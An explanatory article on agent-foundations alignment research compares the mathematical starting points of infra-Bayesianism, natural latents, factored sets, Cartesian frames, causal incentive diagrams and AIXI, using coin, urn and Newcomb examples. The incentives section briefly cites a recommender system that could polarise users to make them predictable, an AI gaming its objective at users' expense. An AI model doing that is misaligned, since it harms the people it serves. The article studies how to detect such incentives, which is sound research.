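# Incompatible mathematical toolkits in theoretical AI alignment research

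## What are these research programs trying to do, and why does each have its own mathematics?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want, even if those systems become far more capable than the people who build them. Much of the work is experimental. Researchers train a model, probe how it behaves and change the training. A smaller part is mathematical and is usually called agent foundations. An agent here is a system that builds a model of the world and uses it to plan towards goals. Researchers hope to define agents precisely enough to prove things about them, but people disagree about whether alignment needs this. LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* page, an index on the web forum where much of this work appears, mentions both people who think alignment depends on clearing up basic confusions about agents and people who prefer more "prosaic" approaches.

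In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Vanessa Kosoy, whose research program of the same name dates from 2018, argues that a mathematical theory would let researchers prove, within a model, that a particular design is aligned. The remaining doubt would then be about the model's assumptions. She compares this with cryptography, where a provably secure protocol still fails to protect a user whose password is a birthday. In her view, experiments alone give little confidence about new scales and architectures. She also argues that the theory's vocabulary would help researchers reason better even if they never calculated anything with it, much as the terms "heat" and "entropy" help engine designers. The difficulty is that a proof is only as reliable as its assumptions, and people in agent foundations disagree about which assumptions to start from.

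### Agents inside their world

Economics and decision theory already have a theory of rational agents. The best-known account of what it lacks is *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. *Embedded Agency* contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Her choice is itself a fact about that world, so she has no function that takes her actions and returns their outcomes. She is smaller than the world and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. She is also made of the same stuff as everything else, so the world can contain copies of her, and she can modify herself.

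The standard theory fits Alexei. Its purest form is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which considers every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers could contain it. Its known optimality results rest on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. Emmy cannot count on realizability. Demski and Garrabrant warn that without it, beliefs can oscillate forever, stated probabilities may not match frequencies, estimates of hidden variables can be bad, and attempts to identify causal structure can fail. They object that AIXI succeeds by being much bigger than its world, which no physical agent is. Their objection is not about AIXI being too slow to run, since a theory of this kind is meant to explain something and doesn't have to be executed.

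### Five programs and their starting questions

Infra-Bayesianism addresses realizability directly. Kosoy and Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor, introduced it in August 2020 to ask what a learner can guarantee when the true environment is not among its hypotheses. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives a small example of the problem. A learner believes it is watching a coin of fixed but unknown bias, and estimates the chance of heads from the flips so far. The coin actually shows one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. The estimate ends up swinging between about one third and two thirds forever, and at the start of each run it favours the face that will not appear in that run.

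*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor and Vanessa, proposes learning some property of the environment instead of the whole environment. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy gave the example of an infinite sequence of bits and the hypothesis that every even-numbered bit is zero. This hypothesis leaves the odd bits open. No single probability distribution can do that, because any distribution assigns probabilities to the odd bits, but a set containing every distribution with zeros in the even places can. Infra-Bayesianism therefore uses convex sets of distributions, which Kosoy and Appel took from an existing field called imprecise probability and then generalised. It is one part of the learning-theoretic agenda, though Kosoy complains that people conflate the two. Another part is the search for regret bounds, which limit how far a learner's reward falls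 short of a stated benchmark. A 2025 paper with Appel as first author joins these two parts by proving regret bounds for hypotheses that are sets of distributions.

John Wentworth and David Lorell began with the problem of translating one mind's concepts into another's. Two minds can make identical predictions using quite different concepts, a difficulty they trace to the philosopher W. V. Quine. Yet babies learn words from a handful of examples, and separately trained neural networks seem to arrive at similar internal representations. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) asks when one agent can guarantee that its concepts are a function of another agent's, given only that the two agree on predictions and that each agent's concepts account for the dependence between the things they both observe. Their standard example of such a concept is the temperature of a gas. Any large chunk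 of the gas reveals the temperature, and an observer who knows it learns nothing more about one chunk from another. They use random variables and Shannon's measures of information because they need to measure how far one variable determines another, and their answer has to hold despite small errors.

Garrabrant developed factored sets because he was dissatisfied with Judea Pearl's theory of causal inference, which uses graphs with arrows from cause to effect to recover causal direction from statistics. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) points out that Pearl's method starts from a given list of variables, which already carries information about how the world divides up. Considering every variable definable on the set of possible worlds would avoid relying on a given list, but many of those variables are functions of one another, and the part of Pearl's theory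 that works from statistics alone has no tools for that case. Garrabrant therefore dropped the graphs and built a theory on partitions, which divide a set into non-overlapping parts that cover it. In episode 9 of AXRP, also from 2021, he tentatively gave a more philosophical reason, "variable non-realism", the view that a variable is nothing beyond its information content. On this view, if X′ is an exact copy of X, it makes no sense to ask which of the two Y depends on.

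Causal incentive analysis kept Pearl's causal graphs. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Everitt, Ortega and colleagues asked which parts of its environment an agent has reason to observe or control, and whether a designer could read the answer off a diagram. *Agent Incentives* (2021), by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, replaced that paper and uses a recommender system as one of its examples. The designers want clicks that come from matching posts to a user's interests, not from polarising the user into someone more predictable. To express that difference, a diagram needs arrows for causal influence and special nodes for the agent's decision and its utility. Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt founded a working group on the subject in late 2020, according to FHI, the Oxford institute where Carey then worked, and the Causal Incentives site now lists causal definitions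 of intent, deception and harm. Some newer theorems concern the agent's own model of the world. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Everitt showed that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. *General agents contain world models* (2025) combines their result with a similar theorem of its own, and concludes that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge of the world than coping with new tasks.

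Universal AI theory, the study of AIXI and its relatives, is the oldest of the five; Hutter set it out in a 2005 book. It concerns what an ideal agent would do if it initially knew only that some computer program generates its observations. Its mathematics is about programs and their lengths, because giving shorter programs more weight turns "prefer the simpler hypothesis" into a formula. Agent-foundations researchers often cite AIXI as an example of what to avoid. Wyeth defends it in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (2026), but warns that his career may bias him in its favour. He argues that neural networks trained on prediction have turned out much like the black-box predictor in AIXI, and that objections about embedded agents may matter less when AI improves gradually. He grants that reinforcement learning does not produce the explicit planner that the theory assumes.

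These researchers have had contact with one another's work. Garrabrant co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, Kosoy takes AIXI as her starting point, and Everitt has published with Hutter. Shane Legg, a co-author of both incentives papers, studied AIXI before he co-founded DeepMind. Their mathematics differs mainly because they hold different things fixed. Everitt's diagrams take as given the variables that Garrabrant wants to derive. Wentworth and Lorell assume two agents who already predict equally well, whereas for Kosoy the hard part is predicting and acting well at all. Wyeth adds that researchers also differ in how much of the agent they expect to see. Causal incentive research presupposes a diagram of the agent's situation, and he worries that this can give an "illusion of control" over how a very capable system divides up the world for itself. Research on natural latents starts by assuming little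 access to the agent's concepts and tries to gain more.

### The basic vocabulary

All five programs use the same elementary probability theory, which a world with one coin and one sensor is enough to show. The coin X lands heads (1) with probability 0.7 and tails (0) otherwise. A noise bit N equals 1 with probability 0.1, independently of the coin. The sensor reads Y = X XOR N, so it matches the coin when N is 0 and shows the opposite when N is 1. This world has four possible outcomes.

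| Coin X | Noise N | Sensor Y | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.03 |

The last column is a probability distribution. It assigns each outcome a non-negative number, and these numbers sum to 1. Each of the other columns is a random variable, a function that assigns a value to every outcome. The sensor reads 1 with probability 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66. Given that reading, the probability of heads rises from 0.7 to 0.63/0.66, or about 0.955.

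A random variable defines a partition, which records which outcomes share a value but not what the values are. The coin's partition separates the top two rows from the bottom two. The sensor's partition groups the first row with the fourth and the second with the third. Garrabrant advised on AXRP thinking of a partition as a question, such as "What did the coin show?"

Two variables are independent when learning one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged, as with X and N. They are conditionally independent given a third variable when the same holds once the third is known. If a second sensor Y′ measures the same coin, with separate noise at the same rate, the two readings are dependent, because Y = 1 raises the probability that Y′ = 1 from 0.66 to about 0.864. The readings are independent given the coin. If it shows heads, for example, each sensor reads 1 with probability 0.9 regardless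 of the other. Conditioning can also create dependence. The coin and the noise bit are independent, but given that the sensor reads 1, the coin shows heads exactly when the noise bit is 0.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable whose values have probabilities p, it is H = −Σ p log₂ p, which gives 1 bit for a fair coin and 0.881 for this one. Seeing the sensor reduces the coin's entropy to an average of 0.425 bits. The drop, 0.456 bits, is the mutual information between X and Y. Seeing the coin would reduce the sensor's entropy by the same amount on average.

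KL divergence measures how badly a distribution Q approximates a distribution P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P log₂(P/Q)

If P is the real coin and Q a fair one, the KL divergence is 0.119 bits per flip. Swapping P and Q gives 0.126, so it is not symmetric. Mutual information is the KL divergence from the actual joint distribution of X and Y to the one they would have if they were independent. Wentworth and Lorell similarly use KL divergence to measure how nearly a conditional independence holds.

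Expected value is the average of a quantity, weighted by probability. Someone who wins 1 for naming the coin's face correctly and 0 otherwise can expect 0.7 by always saying heads, and 0.9 by repeating what the sensor reads. Seeing the sensor raises the expected value by 0.2. Everitt and colleagues say there is an incentive to observe when such a gain is positive.

### Three senses of "incompatible"

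Two toolkits may differ only in notation. For example, partitions and random variables are interchangeable when the variables' values do not matter. Either can express which outcomes a sensor cannot distinguish, and translating between them loses nothing. If two programs differ only in this way, a proved translation makes their results compatible, and researchers only need time to learn the other notation.

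They may instead differ in content, so that one can express something the other cannot. The coin-and-sensor world produces a joint distribution of X and Y, but so does a backward world, where the reading comes first (1 with probability 0.66) and the coin then copies it with suitable errors. Observation alone cannot distinguish the two worlds, but forcing the sensor to read 1 can. The coin then still shows heads with probability 0.7 in the original world, but with probability 0.955 in the backward one. A causal graph records this difference, which is missing from the joint distribution. The graph and its probabilities always determine the distribution, but recovering them from the distribution requires extra information.

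Most seriously, two programs may rest on assumptions that cannot both be true of the same agent in the same world. Realizability is the obvious candidate, since the optimality results for AIXI require it and Kosoy holds that it fails for any realistic agent. Variable non-realism may be another. In one of Pearl's graphs, an arrow from X to Y and an arrow from a perfect copy of X to Y are different claims, but Garrabrant denies that there is a difference. Translating between formalisms cannot remove such a conflict, though researchers can often work despite it. Kosoy, for example, still finds AIXI a useful toy model for some questions. The danger is that someone will borrow a theorem from another program without noticing that its proof needs an assumption that contradicts those of their own program.

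## What does each program take as its basic object?

Kosoy, Wentworth and Garrabrant would each formalize the coin-and-sensor world differently, and each would need a fact about it that the others don't. The theories of agents need an agent in this world, so we add one that plays the same guessing game as before. It sees the sensor's reading and earns 1 if it names the coin's face correctly.

### Interaction histories

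Learning theory begins with an agent and an environment that take turns. The researcher specifies the sets of actions and observations. An interaction history is the sequence of actions and observations so far, such as "reading 1, guess heads, coin shows heads". An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation after any history, and a policy is a rule that picks the agent's next action. Together, a policy and an environment determine a probability distribution over histories.

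In the guessing game, the actions are the two guesses. The observations are the reading and then the coin's face, which the agent sees after guessing. The environment produces a reading of 1 with probability 0.66. The coin shows heads with probability 0.955 after a reading of 1 and 0.206 after a reading of 0, whatever the agent guesses. The agent has four deterministic policies, since it can name either face after either reading. It also needs a reward. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) attaches rewards to "destinies", which are infinite sequences of actions and observations, but one round is enough here. Always guessing heads has a regret of 0.2 per round against the best policy, which is to guess heads after a 1 and tails after a 0.

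This description omits the noise bit, although the agent can work it out afterwards by comparing the reading with the coin. It also omits the direction of causation. The backward world produces the same histories with the same probabilities, so it counts as the same environment unless the agent has another action that forces the sensor's reading.

The agent itself is also missing from the environment. Suppose an engineer inspects the agent's code before the round and makes the sensor err if the agent is going to copy it. The engineer responds to the agent's policy, including what the agent would do after readings it never sees. A standard environment responds only to actions already taken, so it cannot represent the engineer. Aryal and colleagues call environments that respond to the agent's policy "policy-dependent" and give the example of human drivers who anticipate how an autonomous car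 will drive. Universal AI theory also uses interaction histories, which is one reason Demski and Garrabrant could use AIXI to illustrate an agent outside its world.

### Sets of distributions over histories

Infra-Bayesianism keeps the actions, observations, histories and rewards of ordinary learning theory, but its hypotheses give a set of distributions over histories for each policy instead of a single distribution. These sets are called credal sets, a name that *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) credits to Levi. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an introductory series, sets out ordinary learning theory first and then generalises it with credal sets.

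Suppose the agent knows that the coin shows heads with probability 0.7 but knows nothing about the noise, not even whether it depends on the coin. Its hypothesis is the set of all distributions over the four outcomes in which the two heads outcomes have a total probability of 0.7. This set includes the original table and also a table in which the sensor is always wrong, so copying the sensor guarantees nothing, while always saying heads guarantees 0.7. A maximin agent therefore ignores the sensor, and would use it only if the set excluded error rates of 0.3 and above.

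A credal set is a set of probability distributions with no weights on them, so the agent cannot treat a distribution in which its sensor is always wrong as unlikely. It can only leave that distribution out of the set. When the set has one member, the theory reduces to the ordinary one with a single probability distribution. Infradistributions add a scale and an offset to each member, but they start from the same actions and observations.

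Infra-Bayesianism can represent the engineer, because the set may be different for each policy. Aryal and colleagues use this for Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box or leaves it empty based on its forecast of the agent's choice. A hypothesis can even drop the separate slot for actions and become a set of distributions over complete histories of the world, where the agent's policy is one of the facts about each history. The guessing game doesn't need this, but an infra-Bayesian would begin this way to model the agent as part of the world.

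### Named random variables

Wentworth and Lorell treat the coin world as a joint distribution over named variables that assigns probability 0.63 to (X, Y) = (1,1), 0.07 to (1,0), 0.27 to (0,0) and 0.03 to (0,1). They don't need to specify the order of events or anyone's preferences.

Wentworth and Lorell represent the concepts of their two agents, Alice and Bob, as latent variables, which neither agent observes directly. They assume that Alice and Bob agree both on predictions and on some way to divide the observations into separate variables. They usually picture these variables as separated in space or time, though their theorems do not require this.

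In the coin world, the choice of observables determines whether a latent variable has any dependence to explain. If the observables are the coin and the reading, they share 0.456 bits of mutual information, which a latent variable could account for. If the observables are the coin and the noise bit, the four outcomes and their probabilities are the same, but the mutual information is zero and there is nothing to explain. The theory can compare latents for a given set of observables, but the observables themselves are an input.

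Alice and Bob only make predictions. They have no actions, and the joint distribution contains no agent. A researcher could add the guess as a third variable and the reward as a fourth, but the enlarged table would need a probability for each guess. It would then record how often the agent says heads after a reading of 1, but not what else the agent could have done. Causal influence diagrams, which also start from named variables, avoid this problem by using a decision node that has no probabilities until someone chooses a policy, but they require the researcher to supply the arrows.

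### A set and its partitions

Garrabrant starts with less. A factored-set description of the coin world begins with four outcomes, without probabilities or a list of variables. Write each outcome as the coin's value followed by the reading: 11, 10, 00 and 01. A set of four elements has 15 partitions, and every one of them counts as a variable, including some that nobody would bother to name, such as the partition that separates 11 from everything else. Three of the 15 divide the outcomes into two pairs:

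- X, "What did the coin show?": {11, 10} and {00, 01}
- Y, "What did the sensor read?": {11, 01} and {10, 00}
- N, "Did the sensor err?": {11, 00} and {10, 01}

Defining the set of outcomes also defines the noise bit, X XOR Y. In the MIRI talk *Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant stresses that X XOR Y is a variable on the same footing as X and Y, whereas Pearl's approach treats it only as an operation on the variables given at the start.

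A factorization of the set is a collection of partitions, each with more than one part, such that choosing one part from each always leaves exactly one outcome. X and N qualify. "Heads" and "no error" leave only 11, and the other three combinations also leave one outcome each. X, Y and N together do not qualify, because no outcome has heads, a reading of 1 and an error. The numbers of parts have to multiply to four, and all parts of a factor have to be the same size, so there are only four factorizations:

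1. the trivial one, whose single factor puts every outcome in a part of its own
2. X and N
3. Y and N
4. X and Y

The number of factorizations grows quickly with the number of outcomes. A second sensor with its own noise would double the outcomes to eight, and Garrabrant counts 1,681 factorizations for a set of that size.

A factored set is the set of outcomes together with one of these factorizations. The outcomes alone give no reason to prefer one factorization, but probabilities can help, because Garrabrant only allows distributions in which the factors are independent. The outcome 11 has probability 0.63, which matches the product for X and N (0.7 × 0.9) but not for Y and N (0.66 × 0.9 = 0.594) or X and Y (0.7 × 0.66 = 0.462), so only X and N fit. With a fair coin, Y and N would fit too, and if the noise bit were also fair, all three pairs would. Garrabrant lists this last case, the uniform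 distribution on four elements, as one that his theory has no reasonable way to handle.

*Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) presents the same idea in the opposite order. It starts with independent background variables, here the coin and the noise bit, and builds the set of outcomes as their product. What an observer sees is a function of the outcome. Someone who sees only the sensor has two possible observations, although there are four possible outcomes.

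A factor history is the smallest set of factors that determines a given partition. If the factors are X and N, the history of the reading Y is {X, N}, since neither factor determines Y alone, and the history of the coin X is {X}. If the factors are Y and N, the history of X is {Y, N} and the history of Y is {Y}. "History" has a different meaning in learning theory, where an interaction history is an ordered record of one run that grows as the run continues. A factor history has no order, contains no actions, and is the same whichever outcome occurs. The MIRI talk illustrates factor histories with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a fixed rule. The history of "Is this cell alive after one step?" consists of nine questions, one for each starting cell that could affect the answer.

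Partitions do not encode rewards. The partition of the guessing game into rounds the agent wins and rounds it loses would be the same if the agent were rewarded for losing. Garrabrant represents an agent as a partition whose parts are its options, but nothing in the mathematics marks that partition as the agent. He remarks that a factored set model with two factors is in effect a Cartesian frame that does not specify which factor is the agent.

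### A table of choices

Garrabrant's earlier *Cartesian Frames* (2020) defines a Cartesian frame as a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a function that maps each pair of agent and environment options to the resulting world. In the guessing game, the agent's options are the four policies and the environment's are the four combinations of coin and noise. Each cell below gives the coin, the reading and the guess, in that order.

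| Agent's option | Heads, no error | Heads, error | Tails, no error | Tails, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always say heads | 111 | 101 | 001 | 011 |
| Always say tails | 110 | 100 | 000 | 010 |
| Copy the sensor | 111 | 100 | 000 | 011 |
| Say the opposite | 110 | 101 | 001 | 010 |

We can infer from the rows alone that the agent sees the sensor. For any two rows, the table has a row that matches the first whenever the reading is 1 and the second whenever it is 0. Garrabrant calls an event observable when such a row exists for every pair. The coin's face is not observable, because an agent that could say heads exactly when the coin shows heads would have the row 111, 101, 000, 010, which is not in the table.

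Control can be read off in a similar way. The agent controls whether the guess is heads, because the guess is always heads in one row and never heads in another. It does not control whether the guess is right, because every row contains at least one wrong guess.

The rows have no order of importance either. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* argues this using an agent that carries an umbrella or leaves it at home. Although it seems natural to start with the constant options, saying heads and saying tails, and build copying the sensor out of them, one could equally start with matching and mismatching and build the constant options out of those.

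The researcher must supply the split between agent and environment, but other splits are possible. A technician who sets the noise bit, for example, would have a different frame on the same eight worlds. Learning theory, by contrast, normally fixes a single boundary at the start.

The frame has no probabilities, so in the guessing game it cannot show that copying the sensor, which is right 90% of the time, is better than saying the opposite, which is right 10% of the time. Every row wins in exactly two of the four columns, so counting wins rates the two strategies equally. In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) leave probabilities over environments to future work. They expect utilities to be easier to add, and in some of their examples the cells already contain numbers for how much the agent likes each result. Even with probabilities and utilities, a frame would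 only list what the agent could do, and predicting its choice would also require a decision rule.

### The starting points compared

Some formalisms derive what others assume. Learning theorists specify what the agent observes, whereas Garrabrant derives it from the rows of a Cartesian frame. Wentworth and Lorell's approach also requires someone to specify the variables, but a factored set starts with every variable that can be defined on its outcomes.

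| Formalism | Basic object | Assumed given | Derived | Cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning theory | Interaction history | Actions, observations, rewards, possible environments | Expected reward and regret of each policy | An environment that reacts to the policy; an agent inside its world |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Credal set over interaction histories | The same, with sets in place of single distributions | The reward each policy guarantees | Which member of a set is likelier |
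| Natural latents | Named random variables | Their joint distribution | Latents that account for their dependence | Options and rewards |
| Causal influence diagrams | Causal graph with decision and utility nodes | Variables and arrows | Incentives to observe or control | Other ways to divide the world into variables |
| Factored sets | Set of outcomes and its partitions | The outcomes | Possible factorizations; factor histories once one is chosen | Probabilities and rewards, unless added |
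| Cartesian frames | Table of worlds | The split into agent and environment | What the agent can observe and control | How likely each column is; what the agent will choose |

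## How does infra-Bayesianism represent and update beliefs?

A Bayesian learner whose hypotheses don't include the truth can oscillate or, worse, become certain of something false. *Infra-Bayesianism distillation* illustrates this with a world of two bits. Suppose the learner considers only (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0), but the truth is (1,1). When it sees that the first bit is 1, it rules out everything except (1,0) and becomes certain that the second bit is 0.

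Adding the missing hypothesis would fix the toy example, but an agent that is part of its world may have no complete hypothesis to add. Kosoy gave two reasons for this on AXRP. An agent that hears a prediction of its own action can do the opposite, which makes the prediction wrong. An agent also has to compute with all of its hypotheses, so each of them must be simpler to compute than the agent is. The usual argument, that the agent is too small, is weaker because a program can contain a compressed description of itself, as a reader of *Infra-Bayesianism distillation* objected. Since a complete hypothesis may not be available, infra-Bayesianism uses hypotheses that can be true without being complete.

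### Credal sets and what they guarantee

An urn made famous by the economist Daniel Ellsberg gives a small example of an incomplete hypothesis. One third of the balls are red, and the rest are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. If β is the share of black balls, then

P(red) = 1/3, P(black) = β, P(yellow) = 2/3 − β

and β can be anything from 0 to 2/3. The credal set contains one distribution for each β. It is convex, because averaging two of these distributions gives another one, and closed, because it includes both extremes. Under maximin these requirements cost nothing, since an average of two distributions never makes a bet look worse than the less favourable of the two does.

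The lower expectation of a payoff f is its smallest expected value over the credal set C:

E(f) = min over P in C of E_P[f]

Here are the lower expectations of four bets that pay 1 if they win and 0 otherwise.

| Bet wins on | Expected value | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | β | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1 − β | 1/3 |

A maximin agent prefers betting on red to betting on black, but it also prefers betting on black-or-yellow to betting on red-or-yellow. Ellsberg argued that many people have the same preferences. No single probability distribution supports both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires it to be less probable.

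### Why separate updating fails

Suppose the agent has bet on black-or-yellow. Someone draws a ball, announces that it is not yellow, and offers to exchange the bet for one on red-or-yellow. The agent is now really choosing between black and red. The obvious way to update is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set:

P(black | not yellow) = β / (1/3 + β)

P(red | not yellow) = (1/3) / (1/3 + β)

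Black now has a probability between 0 and 2/3, and red between 1/3 and 1. Red has the better worst case, so the agent accepts the exchange. But a policy of exchanging whenever the ball is not yellow wins only on red and yellow balls, so it guarantees only a 1/3 chance of winning, while keeping the bet guarantees 2/3. Before the draw, the agent would pay to stop itself from accepting an offer it will later want to accept. Decision theorists call such an agent dynamically inconsistent.

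The reversal comes from the urn with no black balls, which is the worst case for black after the announcement. Because two thirds of the balls in that urn are yellow, the original bet would have won on most draws and the announcement "not yellow" would have been fairly unlikely, but separate updating discards both facts.

### How the offset restores the plan

An affine measure keeps both facts. It is a pair a = (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ ≥ 0 is a scale and b ≥ 0 is a constant offset. It gives a payoff f the value

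a(f) = λ E_μ[f] + b

Kosoy explained on AXRP that the scale tracks how probable the agent's present situation was beforehand, while the offset tracks the expected reward in situations that did not happen.

Aryal and colleagues give the update for a finite number of outcomes. Let L be 1 on the outcomes that agree with the observation and 0 on the others, and let g be the payoff on the excluded outcomes. Each affine measure then changes as follows:

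(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λ E_μ[(1 − L)g])

The term μL keeps the probabilities of outcomes that agree with the observation and sets the others to zero, without scaling the remaining probabilities back up.

In the urn, every distribution starts with λ = 1 and b = 0, and yellow pays 1 on either bet. After the announcement, red still has weight 1/3 and black has weight β. The offset is 2/3 − β, which is what the agent could have expected to win on yellow. The two options are now worth

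black: β + (2/3 − β) = 2/3

red: 1/3 + (2/3 − β) = 1 − β, which is 1/3 at worst

and the agent keeps its bet, as it had planned.

Diffractor and Vanessa introduced the offset with an example in which the scale makes no difference. The agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In the first possible environment, it earns 1 for naming the face correctly and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Saying "tails" after tails is clearly right, since it earns more in the first environment and the same in the second. Suppose the coin lands heads. Heads had the same probability in both environments, and each answer earns 0 in one of them, so updating each environment separately leaves the agent indifferent. With the offsets included, 0.5 for the first environment and 0.25 for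 the second, saying "tails" guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.5, while saying "heads" guarantees only 0.25.

An ordinary Bayesian can ignore the offset because they have only one distribution, so the offset adds the same constant to every option. In a credal set, the offset differs between members, so it can change which member is the worst.

### Infradistributions and the full update

An infradistribution is a closed convex set of affine measures, normalised so that a payoff of 0 everywhere has lower expectation 0 and a payoff of 1 everywhere has lower expectation 1. An update can disturb this, so the agent then lowers every offset by the same amount and rescales. In terms of the lower expectations from before the observation, the whole update is

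E(f | L, g) = [E(Lf + (1 − L)g) − E((1 − L)g)] / [E(L + (1 − L)g) − E((1 − L)g)]

For a single distribution, g cancels and the update reduces to Bayes' rule. The denominator measures how much the agent's guarantee depends on what happens in its present situation. If it is zero, nothing the agent does can improve that guarantee, and the update is undefined, much like conditioning on an event of probability zero.

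The choice of g can matter a great deal. Suppose the announcement is again "not yellow", but vary what yellow would have paid.

| Payoff on yellow | Belief after "not yellow" | Guarantee for red | Guarantee for black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red 1/3, black 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | Two extreme members: weight 1/2 on red with offset 1/2; weight 1/2 on red and 1 on black with no offset | 1/2 | 1/2 |
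| 0 | Red for certain | 1 | 0 |

When yellow pays 1, the worst urn for the agent is one without yellow balls, and the agent proceeds as if it had that urn. When yellow pays nothing, the worst urn is one without black balls. The members of the belief in the middle row have total weights of 1/2 and 3/2, so that belief is not a credal set.

The top row has only one distribution, the urn without yellow balls, because no payoff between 0 and 1 is worth less under the other urns. Adding those urns would change no worst case, so different sets can represent the same belief. To get a unique set for each belief, Kosoy and Appel use the largest one, which includes every point that never lowers a worst case. Some of these points are signed measures, which put negative weight on some outcomes and compensate with a larger offset. Aryal and colleagues' software instead stores only the corners of the part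 of the set that determines worst cases. The update is linear before rescaling, so it creates no new corners and the list stays finite.

Kosoy prefers another description, in which an infradistribution is a rule that assigns a value to every payoff function. The rule must be monotone, so that raising a payoff never lowers the value, and concave, so that an average of payoff functions is worth at least the average of their values. In Ellsberg's urn, for example, a bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth 0, but half of each bet together is worth 1/3. An ordinary probability distribution is the special case in which the rule is linear. Legendre–Fenchel duality converts between such rules and sets of affine measures.

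### Infinite histories

Unlike the urn, which has three outcomes, an agent that never stops acting has infinitely many possible histories, so the theory needs some measure theory. Kosoy and Appel assume that the outcomes form a compact metric space. Infinite histories form such a space if there are finitely many actions and observations and two histories count as close when they agree for a long time from the start. Compactness ensures that a credal set contains a worst distribution for any continuous payoff, rather than an endless sequence of ever worse ones.

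Kosoy and Appel use the weak topology to define when two distributions are close. In this topology, distributions converge when their expected values converge for every continuous payoff. Two distributions that differ only after a billion steps are therefore close, though they could be as far apart as possible under total variation distance, a stricter and more familiar measure. The weak topology suits a learner that discounts distant rewards and will never have a perfect model.

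The drawback is that L must be continuous too, so the agent can update on the values of the first ten observations but not on infinitely many observations being 1. L can take values between 0 and 1, which lets it represent noisy evidence. For example, when the sensor reads 1 in the coin-and-sensor world, L is 0.9 on heads and 0.1 on tails.

### Two ways to combine hypotheses

A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism distillation* worried that an agent that always plans for the worst possible world would do crazy things. It would, if it had only one enormous credal set. But an infra-Bayesian agent can have many hypotheses with ordinary prior weights, and it assumes the worst only within each of them. Aryal and colleagues call this a classical mixture:

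Σ wᵢΨᵢ = {Σ wᵢaᵢ : aᵢ in Ψᵢ}

A weighted mixture of infradistributions Ψᵢ is the set of all averages formed by taking one affine measure from each Ψᵢ and applying the weights wᵢ. A Knightian mixture is instead the union of the sets Ψᵢ and uses no weights.

Suppose one hypothesis in the guessing game is the original table and another specifies only that the coin shows heads with probability 0.7. Copying the sensor guarantees 0.9 under the original table and 0 under the vaguer hypothesis. If the original table has weight w, copying guarantees 0.9w overall, which beats the 0.7 from always saying heads when w exceeds 7/9. In a Knightian mixture, the original table makes no difference because the vaguer hypothesis already includes it, so the agent ignores the sensor.

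When an observation arrives, the agent updates each hypothesis in a classical mixture separately. It then multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the denominator of the update formula, which corresponds to the probability of the observation in Bayes' rule.

### What the extra generality buys and costs

The main advantage over credal sets is that an agent can recalculate as it goes and still follow its original plan. Kosoy acknowledged on AXRP that credal sets are enough for an agent that chooses its whole policy in advance. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* also defines regret and learnability using credal sets, to keep the mathematics simpler. Much of the theory therefore does not depend on offsets.

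Besides making the mathematics harder, this way of updating makes an agent's beliefs depend on what it wants. In the table for the urn, the agent's belief after "not yellow" depends on what yellow would have paid, so the belief does not describe the urn alone. Two agents could start with the same credal set, see the same evidence, and end up with different beliefs because they want different things. It would therefore be awkward to combine infra-Bayesianism with Wentworth and Lorell's theory, which assumes two agents who agree on predictions and does not cover their goals.

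### Predictors and Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent one. In the version in *Infra-Bayesianism distillation*, the transparent box contains $1, and the opaque box contains $100 if a predictor expected the agent to leave the transparent one. The predictor is always right.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
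|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 100 | 0 |
| Agent takes both | 101 | 1 |

An ordinary environment cannot represent this predictor, just as it could not represent the engineer who inspects the agent's code. An infra-Bayesian agent can have Knightian uncertainty about the prediction, but if it applies maximin to this table, it takes both boxes, because that guarantees 1 instead of 0. Diffractor and Vanessa's "Nirvana trick" changes the reward to infinity in the two cells where the prediction is wrong, so those cells can never be the worst case. Taking one box then guarantees 100 and taking both still guarantees 1, so the agent takes one. Because the predictor never errs, the agent never observes anything that contradicts the infinite reward.

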